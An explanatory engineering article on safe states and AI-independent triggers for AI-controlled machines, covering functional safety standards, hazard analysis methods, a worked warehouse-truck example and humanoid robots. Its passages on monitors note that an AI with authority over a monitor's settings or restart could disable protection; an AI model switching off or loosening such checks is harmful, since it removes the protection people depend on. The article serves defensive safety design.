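# Safe states for AI-controlled systems and triggers that do not depend on the AI

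## What a safe state is, and what makes its trigger independent

A safe state is a condition in which the risk from a technical system is tolerable for as long as the system has to stay there. Engineers choose it in advance and build a mechanism that puts the system into it when something goes wrong. A lift cabin that descends too fast clamps itself to its guide rails, and a railway signal that develops a fault turns red. Safe states belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions and their reliability, which is much older than AI. They matter for AI because companies now let learned software drive cars, run industrial plant and act on computer networks, and a mechanism for stopping such software is of little use if it depends on that software.

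For any AI-controlled system, we can therefore ask what failed or could fail, which safe state the designers chose, what triggers it, and whether that trigger is independent of the AI.

### The model in IEC 61508

Engineers usually start from the model in IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In that model, a piece of equipment creates hazards, a control system runs it in normal operation, and a separate safety function measures what it is doing and moves it to a safe state when a dangerous situation arises. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, repeats the standard's definitions. It defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" in respect of a specific hazardous event. The specific event matters because a state that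 protects against one event may do nothing against another.

In an electric water heater, the control system is the thermostat, which switches the heating element on and off to keep the water at, say, 60 °C. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as water close to boiling in a closed tank. A failure mode is a particular way of failing, such as thermostat contacts that weld together and leave the element on. A failure mode is credible if it is likely enough, given its consequences, that the design must provide for it. Engineers look for credible failure modes through hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards, their causes and the measures needed against them. The heater is in its safe state when the element is off. The trigger path is the chain of sensor, decision logic and actuator that puts the system into its safe state. Here it consists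 of a second thermometer, a switch that opens at 85 °C and the contacts that cut the current.

Two figures describe how well a trigger path works. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the protective function does not work when it is needed. The spurious trip rate is how often the safe state activates when nothing is wrong. A cut-out that opened at 62 °C would catch overheating very early, but it would leave the household with cold water so often that somebody would eventually bypass it.

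In the order of preference that IEC 61508 recognises, designers first try to remove the hazard, for example with a heating element too weak to boil the tank. Guards and devices that perform protective functions come second, and information for users comes last. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers keep the protective parts separate from the rest because the parts that need the highest assurance should be as small and simple as possible. They add that protective systems bring hazards of their own, since a fire-suppression system can fail too.

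### Four kinds of safe state

The simplest safe state is a halt. A treadmill stops its belt when the runner's safety cord pulls out the key. Reduced capability keeps the system working within narrower limits, as when a car's engine electronics detect a fault and limit its speed so that the driver can still reach a garage. In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, an automated vehicle brings itself to a stable stop after a failure, much as a driver who feels faint steers onto the hard shoulder. The stable stopped state is called the minimal risk condition. Handover transfers control from the AI to a person, on site or remote. For example, cruise control switches itself off with a chime when snow covers its radar.

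Whether any of these is safe depends on the situation. A car standing on the hard shoulder is in a tolerable position, and the same car standing on a level crossing is not. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, give this a mathematical form. They write σ for the current situation, such as "clear view" or "blocked view", and X(safe, σ) for the set of vehicle states that are admissible in it. The overall requirement, no collision, never changes. But when a parked lorry hides a pedestrian crossing, somebody may be about to step out, and the set shrinks:

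X(safe, blocked) ⊂ X(safe, clear)

A speed that was safe a second ago may now be unsafe, even though the vehicle has not changed. By contrast, when the vehicle loses grip on the road, the admissible states may stay the same, but the vehicle can no longer reach all of them.

A safe state must also allow the system to remain safe over time. Zheng and colleagues use a control-invariant set: for every state x in the set, some available control action u keeps the next state, f(x, u), inside the set. A car that has not yet hit a wall but can no longer brake in time fails this test. How long a state stays safe can also depend on limited supplies. A hovering drone is safe while its battery lasts, and passengers can wait in a stopped lift for an hour but not for two days.

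Some systems can stop. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, mention railway signals, which go to "stop" on any of a number of faults, and the systems that trip a nuclear reactor. A tripped reactor still needs cooling because its fuel goes on producing heat. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so it needs a fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood than the AI, to take over and keep working until the aircraft is on the ground. Zheng and colleagues find the same division in research on vehicles, between filters that correct the controller's commands while the journey continues and supervisors that end the journey.

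Handover depends on a person who is ready and understands the situation. Vehicles at Level 4 automation and above operate without a human fallback, so they cannot hand over to a driver. Where a driver is present, taking over can make matters worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an edition identical to TR 5469, gives the example of a driver who is unaware of black ice on the road, cannot see why the car is going so carefully, and takes control.

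### What a learned controller changes

The primary AI system is the learned component that controls the system in normal operation. It has the same role as the thermostat in the water heater, but it fails differently. Functional safety distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause, such as a design error, and persist until somebody changes the design. A neural network's errors are closer to design errors, but nobody can point to a faulty line of code, because the network's behavior depends on millions or even billions of numerical weights adjusted in training. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, the hope is that a network that works on its training examples will also work on similar ones.

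Such a controller can be wrong even when none of its parts has failed. Classifiers often "fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs", according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, so a network's own confidence score is a poor alarm. The same document describes two ways a sound model can become unreliable. In data drift, the inputs stop resembling the training data, for instance because a technician has fitted a new sensor with a different bias voltage. In concept drift, the right answer changes while the inputs look the same. For example, if a model judges how close a worker may come to a machine, and the plant later runs the machine faster, the distances the model accepts will be too short. A hardware self-test would not detect this problem, because the sensors still work correctly.

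Nor does anyone have an established failure rate for a component of this kind. Testing alone cannot supply one at the levels that safety demands. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another n failure-free hours at about one half. One way to derive the figure is to treat every constant failure rate λ as equally plausible at the outset. After n hours without failure, the probability density of λ is n·e^(−nλ), and the chance of surviving a further t hours is

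P = ∫ n·e^(−nλ)·e^(−λt) dλ = n / (n + t), with λ running from 0 to infinity,

which is one half when t = n. Civil aviation requires a rate of catastrophic failures no worse than about one in 10⁹ hours. A test of that length would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Makers of conventional software escape the problem because they can explain why the software works. That prior confidence makes n failure-free hours good evidence for about 10n more. AI components may not qualify for this calculation, Bloomfield and Rushby warn, because the explanation is missing.

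An attacker can also manipulate the inputs. Carefully computed changes to an image, invisible to a person, can completely change a network's output, and researchers have produced the same effect with stickers on real objects. Ordinary security standards deal with inputs that corrupt the running software, but they do not suffice against inputs that leave the software intact and lead it to a wrong result. TR 5469 adds that such inputs tend to work across different network designs, which makes one neural network a weaker check on another.

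In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critical discussion of TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how to verify learned subsystems for safety-critical use. Winther and Fredriksen conclude from this difficulty that a company can use AI safely without proving the AI itself safe, if other parts of the system guarantee the safe state. The proof then has to cover those parts, and above all their independence.

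### What a trigger can share with the AI

Independence is the property that whatever disables the primary AI system does not also disable the trigger path. Its opposite is the common-cause failure, one event that disables several parts that the designers assumed would fail separately; even rare events of this sort can cancel most of the benefit of a second safeguard. A trigger path can share five things with the AI:

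- Sensors: if both read the same camera, mud on the lens affects both. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car with camera-based AI could have a separate collision-avoidance function with lidar or radar and simple rules.
- Computing: a trigger that runs as a program on the AI's computer stops when that computer crashes. TR 5469 mentions sandboxes and hypervisors, software that keeps programs on one machine apart. These can prevent one program from corrupting another, but both programs still need the same processor.
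- Power: one blown fuse can silence both. Designers often get round this by making the loss of power the trigger. A brake that a spring closes and an electromagnet holds open will engage when the current fails. The trick works only where a halt is safe.
- Actuators: if the water heater's thermostat and its cut-out open the same pair of contacts, neither can do anything once those contacts have welded.
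- People and permissions: an operator who is tired of spurious trips may bypass the trigger, and a remote administrator may switch it off by mistake. The AI may be able to do so as well. What counts is its authority, the range of actions a component is physically or technically able to carry out. An AI whose account can edit the monitor's settings can disable the monitor through an ordinary error, without anything resembling intent.

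Sensors are often the hardest of the five to separate. A safeguard for a tank may need only a thermometer, but one for a car has to distinguish a cyclist from a road sign. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that conventional engineering alone can supply the safeguards for self-driving cars and many other systems, because the safeguard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings. They propose layers in which progressively simpler components check a safeguard that contains some AI, down to a last component that engineers can fully understand. Winther and Fredriksen are more optimistic about simple rules, though they concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option in autonomous driving. Their collision example shows that a separate sensor is possible, but not that radar and a few rules would handle every street scene.

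### Monitoring the outputs or the state

A monitor is a component that checks the AI's outputs, or the state of the system, and can set off the safe state. An output monitor compares each command with a limit before the command reaches the actuators, so it can act before the command takes effect. But a command can be within its limits and still be wrong. If the monitor on a water heater permits anything from 0 to 3 kW, it will permit 3 kW for ten hours. An output monitor also misses trouble that starts elsewhere, such as a valve that sticks after a correct command. When the limits are tightened, the AI's behaviour begins to mimic the limiter, as TR 5469 notes, and the reason for having the AI disappears.

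A state monitor measures the equipment, for example the temperature in a tank or the speed of a car, so it can detect a dangerous development whatever the cause. Winther and Fredriksen favour state monitors where the process is slow enough, because they leave the AI the most freedom and intervene only at the last possible moment. A state monitor misses anything it has no sensor for. If it measures only speed and position, for example, it gives no warning of a pedestrian behind a lorry. It can also act too late, because it detects a bad command only through its effects.

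Some designs also check the AI's inputs for data unlike the training data. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, simple upper and lower bounds are unlikely to find the gaps in the training data when there are many input variables, and more elaborate anomaly detectors again raise the question of how far they can be trusted.

Winther and Fredriksen describe two cases where a company adds AI to an existing plant. In the first, the plant already has an independent safety function. The company keeps the old control logic and adds a state monitor, which decides in every control cycle whether the AI or the old logic runs the next one. If the monitor misses something, the safety function still acts, and the main consequence of the AI's errors is extra shutdowns. In the second, the plant has no separate safety function, so the company must show that the monitor detects a departure from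 set bounds in time, that the old logic can avoid an unsafe state from that point on, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old logic fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider this viable in many situations, depending on how fast the process can change.

### The time limit

Every trigger has to satisfy one inequality:

detection time + reaction time < time until harm

Reaction time here includes the physical movement into the safe state. The water heater easily meets the condition. A 3 kW element warms 100 litres of water by about 0.43 °C a minute, so heating the water from 70 °C to 100 °C takes roughly 70 minutes, and a cheap thermometer is good enough.

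A vehicle has far less time. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a car braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, plus the 5 metres it travels in the half second it takes to detect a hazard and engage the brakes. If somebody steps out 12 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 20 km/h even if the trigger works as designed. At 31 km/h, it would have stopped before reaching them. The car therefore has to be driving more slowly already wherever a person might be hidden.

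For this reason, TR 5469 asks designers of monitors for moving systems to ensure that the system can still reach the safe state when the monitor detects a problem, given the system's inertia. Control theory has tools for calculating where this stops being possible, such as barrier functions, which define a region that a suitable controller can always keep the system inside. These regions tend to be smaller than they need to be. Setting an earlier threshold causes more spurious trips, while waiting for a second reading to confirm the first uses up some of the time available to reach the safe state.

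### TR 5469 and its successors

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It favors making the architecture robust enough to tolerate a failure over only improving the AI. It describes several options, which designers can combine. A back-up built with non-AI techniques, which may be another controller or just "power off", can take over. A supervisor can confine the AI to a safe subset of actions. Several learned models, ideally with different training data, hardware and sensors, can run side by side while a voter combines their outputs.

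The report also grades uses of AI by their effect on safety. At Level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system in operation. At Level B, engineers use it only during development. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. At Level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", so engineers can apply existing functional safety concepts whatever kind of AI they use, even one that keeps learning in service. At the other levels, according to the report, no adequate methods were known for the least understood class of AI technology.

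A separate shutdown system is not enough by itself to put an AI controller at Level D. In TR 5469, an example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often the plant needs its safety system. If a new controller drives a plant to its limits ten times as often, and the shutdown system's probability of failure on demand stays the same, the expected number of failures to shut down also rises tenfold. This qualifies Winther and Fredriksen's view that extra activations are mainly a matter of reliability.

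A technical report gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor that will set them, the technical specification TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. A joint group of experts on AI and functional safety is writing the specification. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project on 6 May 2024 and replaced it with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements part will also cover conventional safety functions around a system that uses AI, according to the *Artificial intelligence* project entry from DIN, the German standards body.

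The last recorded stage of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, the volume of examples, is a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The catalogue entries for the series list projects but no published part. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a forum post by the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the mood before a meeting of the group in Sydney. He thought an engineer defending the use of AI in a safety function today would be asked why he took the risk, but might someday have to explain why he had left AI out.

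## Choosing safe states for a warehouse robot, on wheels and on legs

A driverless warehouse truck is among the easier machines to make safe, because it can stop almost anywhere and stay there. Suppose such a truck weighs 600 kg with its load, carries pallets between racks and packing stations, and shares the aisles with people. Its main computer runs a neural network, the primary AI system, which takes images from four cameras, recognises people and obstacles, and estimates the truck's position. The network sends a speed and a steering angle to the motor drives fifty times a second. The motors can drive the truck at up to 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h). The truck and its figures are invented, but engineers would analyse a real one in the same way.

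### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the components, writes down how each one can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the machine and on the people nearby. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned components, calls this a forward analysis. In a backward analysis, such as a fault tree, engineers start from a hazard and look for its causes.

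On the truck, a wheel encoder, the sensor that counts the turns of a wheel, may stick at zero. The drive then registers no movement and adds power, so the truck speeds up. Or the relay contacts that cut the motor current may weld together, in which case a stop signal arrives and the motors keep turning. Analysts often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), frequency of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D), and multiply the scores:

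risk priority number = S × O × D

If the encoder scores 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 and the relay 9 × 2 × 7 = 126, the relay comes first.

The worksheet also needs a line for the neural network failing to recognise a person. Severity might be 9, and difficulty of detection 8, because the network does not signal its errors. But the network has no established failure rate, so the analyst could defend almost any score for occurrence. The product of the three scores could then be anything from 72 to 720, and the network's place in the ranking would depend on a guess.

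FMEA also takes the parts one at a time. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that this assumes accidents are caused by failed parts, and they describe several accidents in which no part failed. In one of these, the touchdown sensors in the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew that such sensors did this, but nobody had included this behaviour in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

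### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Leveson and Thomas recommend systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. First, the analyst names the losses and hazards to avoid. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which component or person can command which other and what feedback comes back. Third, the analyst checks every command in the diagram for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Fourth, the analyst looks for scenarios that could cause those actions.

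A control action can be unsafe in four ways. For the truck, they might look like this:

- The command is missing: the AI does not order a stop when somebody is standing in the truck's path.
- The command is given: the AI orders the truck to drive off while a worker is leaning over the load.
- The timing or order is wrong: the AI orders a stop once the person is already inside the braking distance.
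- The duration is wrong: the AI releases the brake before the truck has come to rest on a ramp.

Each entry has to state its context, because driving off is the truck's normal job and becomes unsafe only in some situations, such as when somebody is leaning over the load. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, and they count a command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction under the second type. Only the categories are complete, so an analyst can still overlook a context. *Safety* cautions that no technique guarantees that engineers will find every hazard.

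STPA is good at finding hazards that arise from interactions between working parts. Suppose the truck also has a laser scanner that stops it when something enters a protective field ahead. At a loading bay the truck has to drive right up to a rack, which the scanner would treat as an obstacle, so the designers make the scanner switch to a much smaller field there. The AI's position estimate triggers the switch. If the estimate is wrong by one aisle while the truck is in a busy passage, the scanner switches to the small field exactly as specified, and most of the protection is lost.

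In an FMEA, the position error and the scanner are listed on separate lines. A careful analyst may notice the link, but the worksheet doesn't show it. In STPA, the switching signal is a command in the diagram, and "small field selected while the truck is in an aisle" is an unsafe control action of the second type. The designers can remove the dependence by taking the signal from magnetic markers in the floor of the bay. Leveson and Thomas report a similar hidden link in an aircraft. Valves were supposed to steer smoke from a malfunctioning battery away from the cabin, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the valves.

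FMEA is better than STPA at finding hardware failures. An analyst using STPA reaches the welded relay only in the fourth step, as one reason why the truck might not carry out a stop command, and may look no further. An analyst using FMEA goes through every relay, connector and brake spring on the parts list. The failure rates in an FMEA worksheet also help engineers calculate how reliable a trigger path is, whereas STPA produces no failure rates.

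Leveson and Thomas would dispute this division of labour. They say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. But Leveson created STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons. For a machine with a neural network and a relay that can weld shut, the cautious choice is to use STPA together with an older method. Researchers have since applied STPA to loss of control over AI agents.

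### Which failures of an AI are credible

Engineers need some idea of how likely a failure mode is to decide whether it is credible. They can look up how often a relay fails, but they have no such figure for the neural network, and even hardware figures can be misleading. The maker of the aircraft batteries had estimated one case of venting in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

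According to JASA (2025), the Japanese association for embedded systems, analysts using STPA wait until the fourth step, when they look for scenarios, to ask whether an unsafe control action identified in the third could really happen. They may drop an action that is logically possible but obviously cannot occur, provided that they record the reason. Anyone who wants to leave a failure out must therefore justify doing so. This is hard for a neural network, because a clean test record does not show that a command cannot occur.

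One answer is to stop estimating and assume that the AI can issue the worst command within its authority, at the worst moment. *Safety* comes close to this when it advises developers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component. If U is the set of all commands that the AI is able to give, and x is the present state of the truck, the design has to satisfy

detection time + reaction time < time until harm(x, u), for every u in U

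This condition contains no probability for the AI, only probabilities for the scanner, the relays and the brakes, which engineers know how to estimate. U must include silence, since a frozen computer sends nothing. It must also include sequences of commands, because a truck that repeatedly starts and brakes in quick succession can throw off its load even if each command is harmless on its own. U also includes commands unrelated to driving. If the AI can shrink the scanner's field or restart the truck after a protective stop, the designers have to assume that it will do so at the wrong time.

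The assumption is hard to meet for the monitor too. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examine a common arrangement in which a simple monitor restricts a complex component to safe outputs. They point out that this is sufficient only if the monitor can step in however the complex component fails. Otherwise, safety still depends partly on the complex component, and somebody has to produce evidence about that component.

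Skoglund and colleagues use the example of a neural network that estimates how full a car battery is. A conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature to block outputs that could lead to thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself uncontrollably. The monitor has a harder time detecting an estimate that is stuck at a plausible value. They therefore assign part of that problem to the network and propose tests with deliberately disturbed sensor inputs.

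The assumption may seem too conservative. When a network has recognised people correctly for months, its remaining errors are not aimed at causing harm, and they probably cluster in conditions that engineers can name, such as glare or unfamiliar clothing. Every guard against an unlikely command costs money and adds spurious trips, which tempt staff to bypass it. Taken literally, the assumption would require a fence around any powerful machine.

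Designers can address many of these failures by limiting what the AI controls. If the motor drives limit speed to 2 m/s, the AI cannot make the truck go faster than that, and the truck's maximum kinetic energy falls from about 3,700 to 1,200 joules. If the AI has no connection to the scanner's settings or the restart button, it cannot change the settings or trigger a restart. Neither measure requires engineers to show that the network has improved.

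The reply is convincing as long as the machine can do its task without dangerous speed or force. A truck can work at 2 m/s, but a two-legged robot has to move its joints fast and forcefully to catch its balance, so designers cannot remove that ability.

### Safe states and triggers for the truck

With the speed limit in place, five failure modes cover most of what can go wrong with the AI itself.

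| Failure mode | Hazard | Safe state | Trigger that does not depend on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does not recognise a person | The truck moves towards somebody it could hit | Halt | A safety-rated laser scanner cuts the drive when anything enters its field |
| The AI commands an excessive speed | The truck can no longer stop within the scanner's range | Reduced capability: at most 2 m/s | The motor drive enforces the limit, using its own speed sensor |
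| The AI loses its position | The truck enters a footpath or nears the edge of a loading dock | Crawl to a bay along a floor strip, or halt | A reader compares floor markers with the position that the AI reports |
| The AI computer freezes | The truck goes on carrying out the last command | Halt | A watchdog timer expires |
| The AI cannot identify an obstruction | The truck pushes through something that hides a person | Handover, with a halt as the default | The scanner has stopped the truck; a timer calls an operator |

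The laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane a little above the floor and calculates distances from the returning light. It stops the truck for people and pallets alike, so the trigger does not depend on learned perception to tell them apart. But the scanner cannot detect anything above that plane, such as a load sticking out of a rack at chest height or the upper body of somebody bending down from a platform.

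Engineers grade a machine's safety-rated protective functions by performance level, from a to e. Level d corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Measuring a camera-based neural network's accuracy on test images is not enough to assign it a performance level.

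The speed limit must use its own sensor. If the drive and the AI shared an encoder and it stuck at zero, the limit would allow more power when the truck was already too fast. A second encoder on another wheel solves this, and the drive can cut power if the two disagree.

A safe state is harder to choose when the truck has lost its position. The truck cannot crawl to a bay it cannot locate, so the AI must not steer it there. The fallback controller could be a simple circuit that follows a magnetic strip in the floor at 0.3 m/s. Where there is no strip, the truck halts. Halting is usually tolerable, but not in front of a fire exit, so the warehouse layout has to keep the truck's routes away from such places.

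A watchdog timer is a small counter with its own clock. Suppose it counts down from 100 milliseconds and the AI computer has to restart it in each 20-millisecond control cycle. If the computer freezes, the counter reaches zero and opens a contact that cuts the drive. At 2 m/s, the truck travels about 0.2 m before that happens.

If a separate background program sends the watchdog's restart signal, the watchdog may not detect that the neural network has hung, because that program can keep running. The signal should come at the end of each cycle, after the network has received a new image and produced a new command. Even then, the watchdog detects only lateness, so it won't trip if the network sends wrong commands on time.

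The ambiguous obstruction might be a sheet of plastic across the aisle, or a heap of cartons with somebody kneeling behind it. Once the scanner has stopped the truck, a remote operator can look at the raw camera picture and let the truck continue at a crawl, with the scanner still active and its field reduced to suit the low speed. If the operator does not answer or the network connection is down, the truck stays where it is, so that the decision does not pass to the AI.

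The triggers also depend on one another. The scanner protects people only if the truck is moving slowly enough to stop within the scanner's range, so if the speed limit fails, the scanner's protection fails too. The scanner, drive and watchdog may all draw on the same 24-volt supply. If that supply is lost, spring-applied brakes stop the truck.

### How far the scanner must reach

The truck's speed and brakes determine the size of the scanner's field. At 2 m/s, with 0.3 seconds between detection and the start of braking, the truck first travels 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m. Braking at 1.5 m/s² then takes another 2² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m, so the truck travels 1.93 m in all before it stops.

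A person may be walking towards it during this time. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective devices, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. The truck needs 0.3 s to react and 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 s to brake, so the person covers 1.6 × 1.63 = 2.61 m. In general,

S = v·t + v²/(2a) + K·(t + v/a)

where v is the truck's speed, t the reaction time, a the braking rate and K the walking speed of the person. For the truck, S is just under 4.55 m, so the scanner must detect a person at least 4.5 m away, plus an allowance for measurement errors.

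The person's movement accounts for more than half of this distance. If designers left it out and set the field to 2 m, the truck would stop in time for a parked pallet but would hit someone walking towards it.

S depends strongly on speed and braking rate. It would be 9.3 m at 3.5 m/s, the speed the motors could reach without the limit, but only 2.2 m at 1 m/s. If a heavy load or a wet floor reduced the braking rate to 1 m/s², S at 2 m/s would rise to 6.3 m, and a field set for 4.5 m would be too short even though the scanner and brakes both worked. Maintenance staff therefore have to test the braking distance as well as the scanner.

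The formula also assumes that the scanner has a clear view. If somebody steps out from behind a rack 1 m ahead and stands still, the truck can stop in time only if it was moving at 1.3 m/s or less. So the speed limit has to be lower at rack ends than in open aisles, and floor markers should set it, for the same reason as at the loading bay.

### Stop categories and robot standards

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to halt a machine, called stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically. In a category 1 stop, the actuators keep their power while the machine slows down under control, and lose it when the machine is at rest. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but the power stays on.

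Category 1 is often the best choice for the truck. The truck brakes smoothly, so the pallet stays in place, and once the power is off, no command from the AI can move the truck again. Category 0 is the fallback if the drive electronics fail, though the load may shift. Category 2 suits a short wait for a pedestrian, but the motors still have power, so a separate function has to check that the truck stays still.

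The two parts of ISO 10218:2025 cover industrial robots and their installation in a workplace. The standard is written mainly for robot arms. Robots must have an emergency stop and a protective stop, and the emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 because it must end by removing power. The 2025 edition states the reliability requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition, and it incorporates rules for applications in which people share the robot's space. For example, the installer may have the robot slow down and stop as a person approaches, using a calculation much like the one above, or limit the force and pressure of any contact.

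These rules do not cover walking robots. When ISO, the international standards organisation, received the proposal for a new standard, it noted that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 on service robots excludes industrial sites. An ISO working draft on industrial mobile robots that travel on the ground also excludes balancing robots. The example truck falls under ISO 3691-4.

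### A robot that falls when the power is cut

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting the power, which makes the truck safe, makes the humanoid fall. If a 129 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops from 1 m to 0.2 m, it releases about 1,000 joules, almost as much as the kinetic energy of the 600 kg truck at full speed.

The fall is also quick. If the knees give way, the body drops 0.8 m in about 0.4 seconds. A robot 1.8 m tall that topples stiffly from a lean of 5 degrees takes about 1.3 seconds to fall and can hit anything within 1.8 m. In that time a person can walk another 2 m. A category 0 stop would therefore be safe only if nobody was within about 4 m when it began, but the robot usually stops because somebody is close.

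This changes the table for the truck in almost every row. The entries are again illustrative.

| Failure mode | Hazard | Safe state | Trigger that does not depend on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does not recognise a person | The robot walks into somebody or hits them with an arm | Stand still under power; sit down if there is room | A safety controller with its own presence sensors, or scanners mounted in the building |
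| The AI commands excessive speed or force | An arm strikes somebody, or the robot loses its balance | Reduced capability: slow walking, weak arms | Limits in the joint drives, with an exception for balance in the legs |
| The AI loses its position | The robot leaves its area or reaches a stair | Stand still, then sit | A light barrier at the edge of the area |
| The AI computer freezes | Balance control stops and the robot falls | Sit down under a fallback controller | A watchdog timer starts the fallback controller on another processor |
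| The AI cannot identify an obstruction | The robot steps on something unstable | Handover, with sitting as the default | The safety controller has stopped the robot; a timer calls an operator |
| A joint or the battery fails | The robot falls | None may be reachable: keep people out of range | A barrier that needs no signal |

The legged robot can use much the same triggers as the wheeled one, but its safe states are harder to achieve. Sitting down is a category 1 stop, in which the motors lower the body before the power goes off. Standing still is a category 2 stop, in which the motors stay powered. Both need working motors, joint sensors, a charged battery and a controller that keeps the robot balanced. If the AI also does the balancing, the robot can't sit down or stand safely when the AI computer freezes, even if the watchdog is fully independent. The fallback controller therefore has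 to be able to balance the robot, which makes it far more complicated than a spring-applied brake.

The exception in the second row weakens the argument from narrowed authority. Capping the speed of the arms has little downside, but capping the speed of the legs may prevent the quick step that would have saved the robot from falling, so the limit itself can cause the hazard. The last row has no equivalent for a wheeled truck, which stays parked when its battery is dead.

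David Brandt, chief technology officer of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, also warns in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a power failure, a defect or a software error can make a humanoid fall, which is a physical danger with any machine over 30 kg. His company sells a competing kind of robot, but the danger exists regardless. He expects requirements up to performance level e, the strictest, depending on the surroundings.

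### Humanoids at work in 2025 and 2026

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes the humanoid robot Digit, which moves bins and other loads in factories and warehouses. Its *Built for the Real World* describes how the company added protection step by step. It built in a safety programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated industrial computer that intervenes when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a hand-held control unit for staff on site and a category 1 stop, which also acts when communication with the robot is lost. According to The Robot Report, the safety PLC's functions meet performance level d.

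This trigger path is separate in the sense that matters for the truck. Agility still judged that the path could not guarantee the safety of people nearby, and kept every robot in the field behind a barrier. Wise, then speaking for the company, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that "zero" humanoids were safe enough to work in the same space as people.

Barriers take up a lot of space in a warehouse. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained that nobody can install 150 robots if each needs its own 10-by-20-foot enclosure. In September 2026, the company presented the Digit 5 as a robot that can work without barriers. It uses AI and new sensors to detect people, signals its next movement with lights and sounds, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. According to techAU's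 *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, the robot weighs 129 kg, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if somebody comes too close.

In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the robot moves aside or waits when a person is some way off, and may fold its legs and sit when the person comes very close. He contrasts these graded responses with a switch that turns the robot off. Crouching makes sense because a lower robot has less far to fall. But the robot crouches when the person is already near, and it has to keep its balance throughout.

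The independence of the Digit 5's trigger is less clear than its safe state. A separate controller gives the order, but AI helps detect the person, so a perception error could keep the controller from acting. Velagapudi would say only that the robot uses several types of vision-based sensor. He called its Nvidia computer central to the product's computing and also part of the safety case, the documented argument that the robot is safe. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that Amit Goel of Nvidia argued at a trade fair that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange much more information. Richer information can prevent needless stops, but it also means the two share more, so the safety case will have to show that a fault in one cannot disable the other.

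Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Even if there had been no accidents, that would still be too few hours to demonstrate performance level d, which corresponds to one dangerous failure every one to ten million hours. The earlier robots also worked behind barriers.

Other makers deal with the fall differently. Neura Robotics, a German company, says that its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance when, for instance, a knee joint stops responding. If that fails, it collapses onto itself instead of toppling. This would shrink the area in which the robot can hurt somebody, but the description comes from the founder, who gave no measurements. Dexmate, in California, puts its robots on wheeled bases with the battery at the bottom. This is the better solution under functional safety's order of preference, because it removes the hazard of falling when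 power is lost and so makes simply halting a safe state again.

Some companies also place sensors in the building. Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several such sources, so that a robot can respond to a person its own cameras have missed. A sensor on a wall does not share the robot's lens, computer or battery, but it depends on a radio link, so the robot has to stop if that link breaks.

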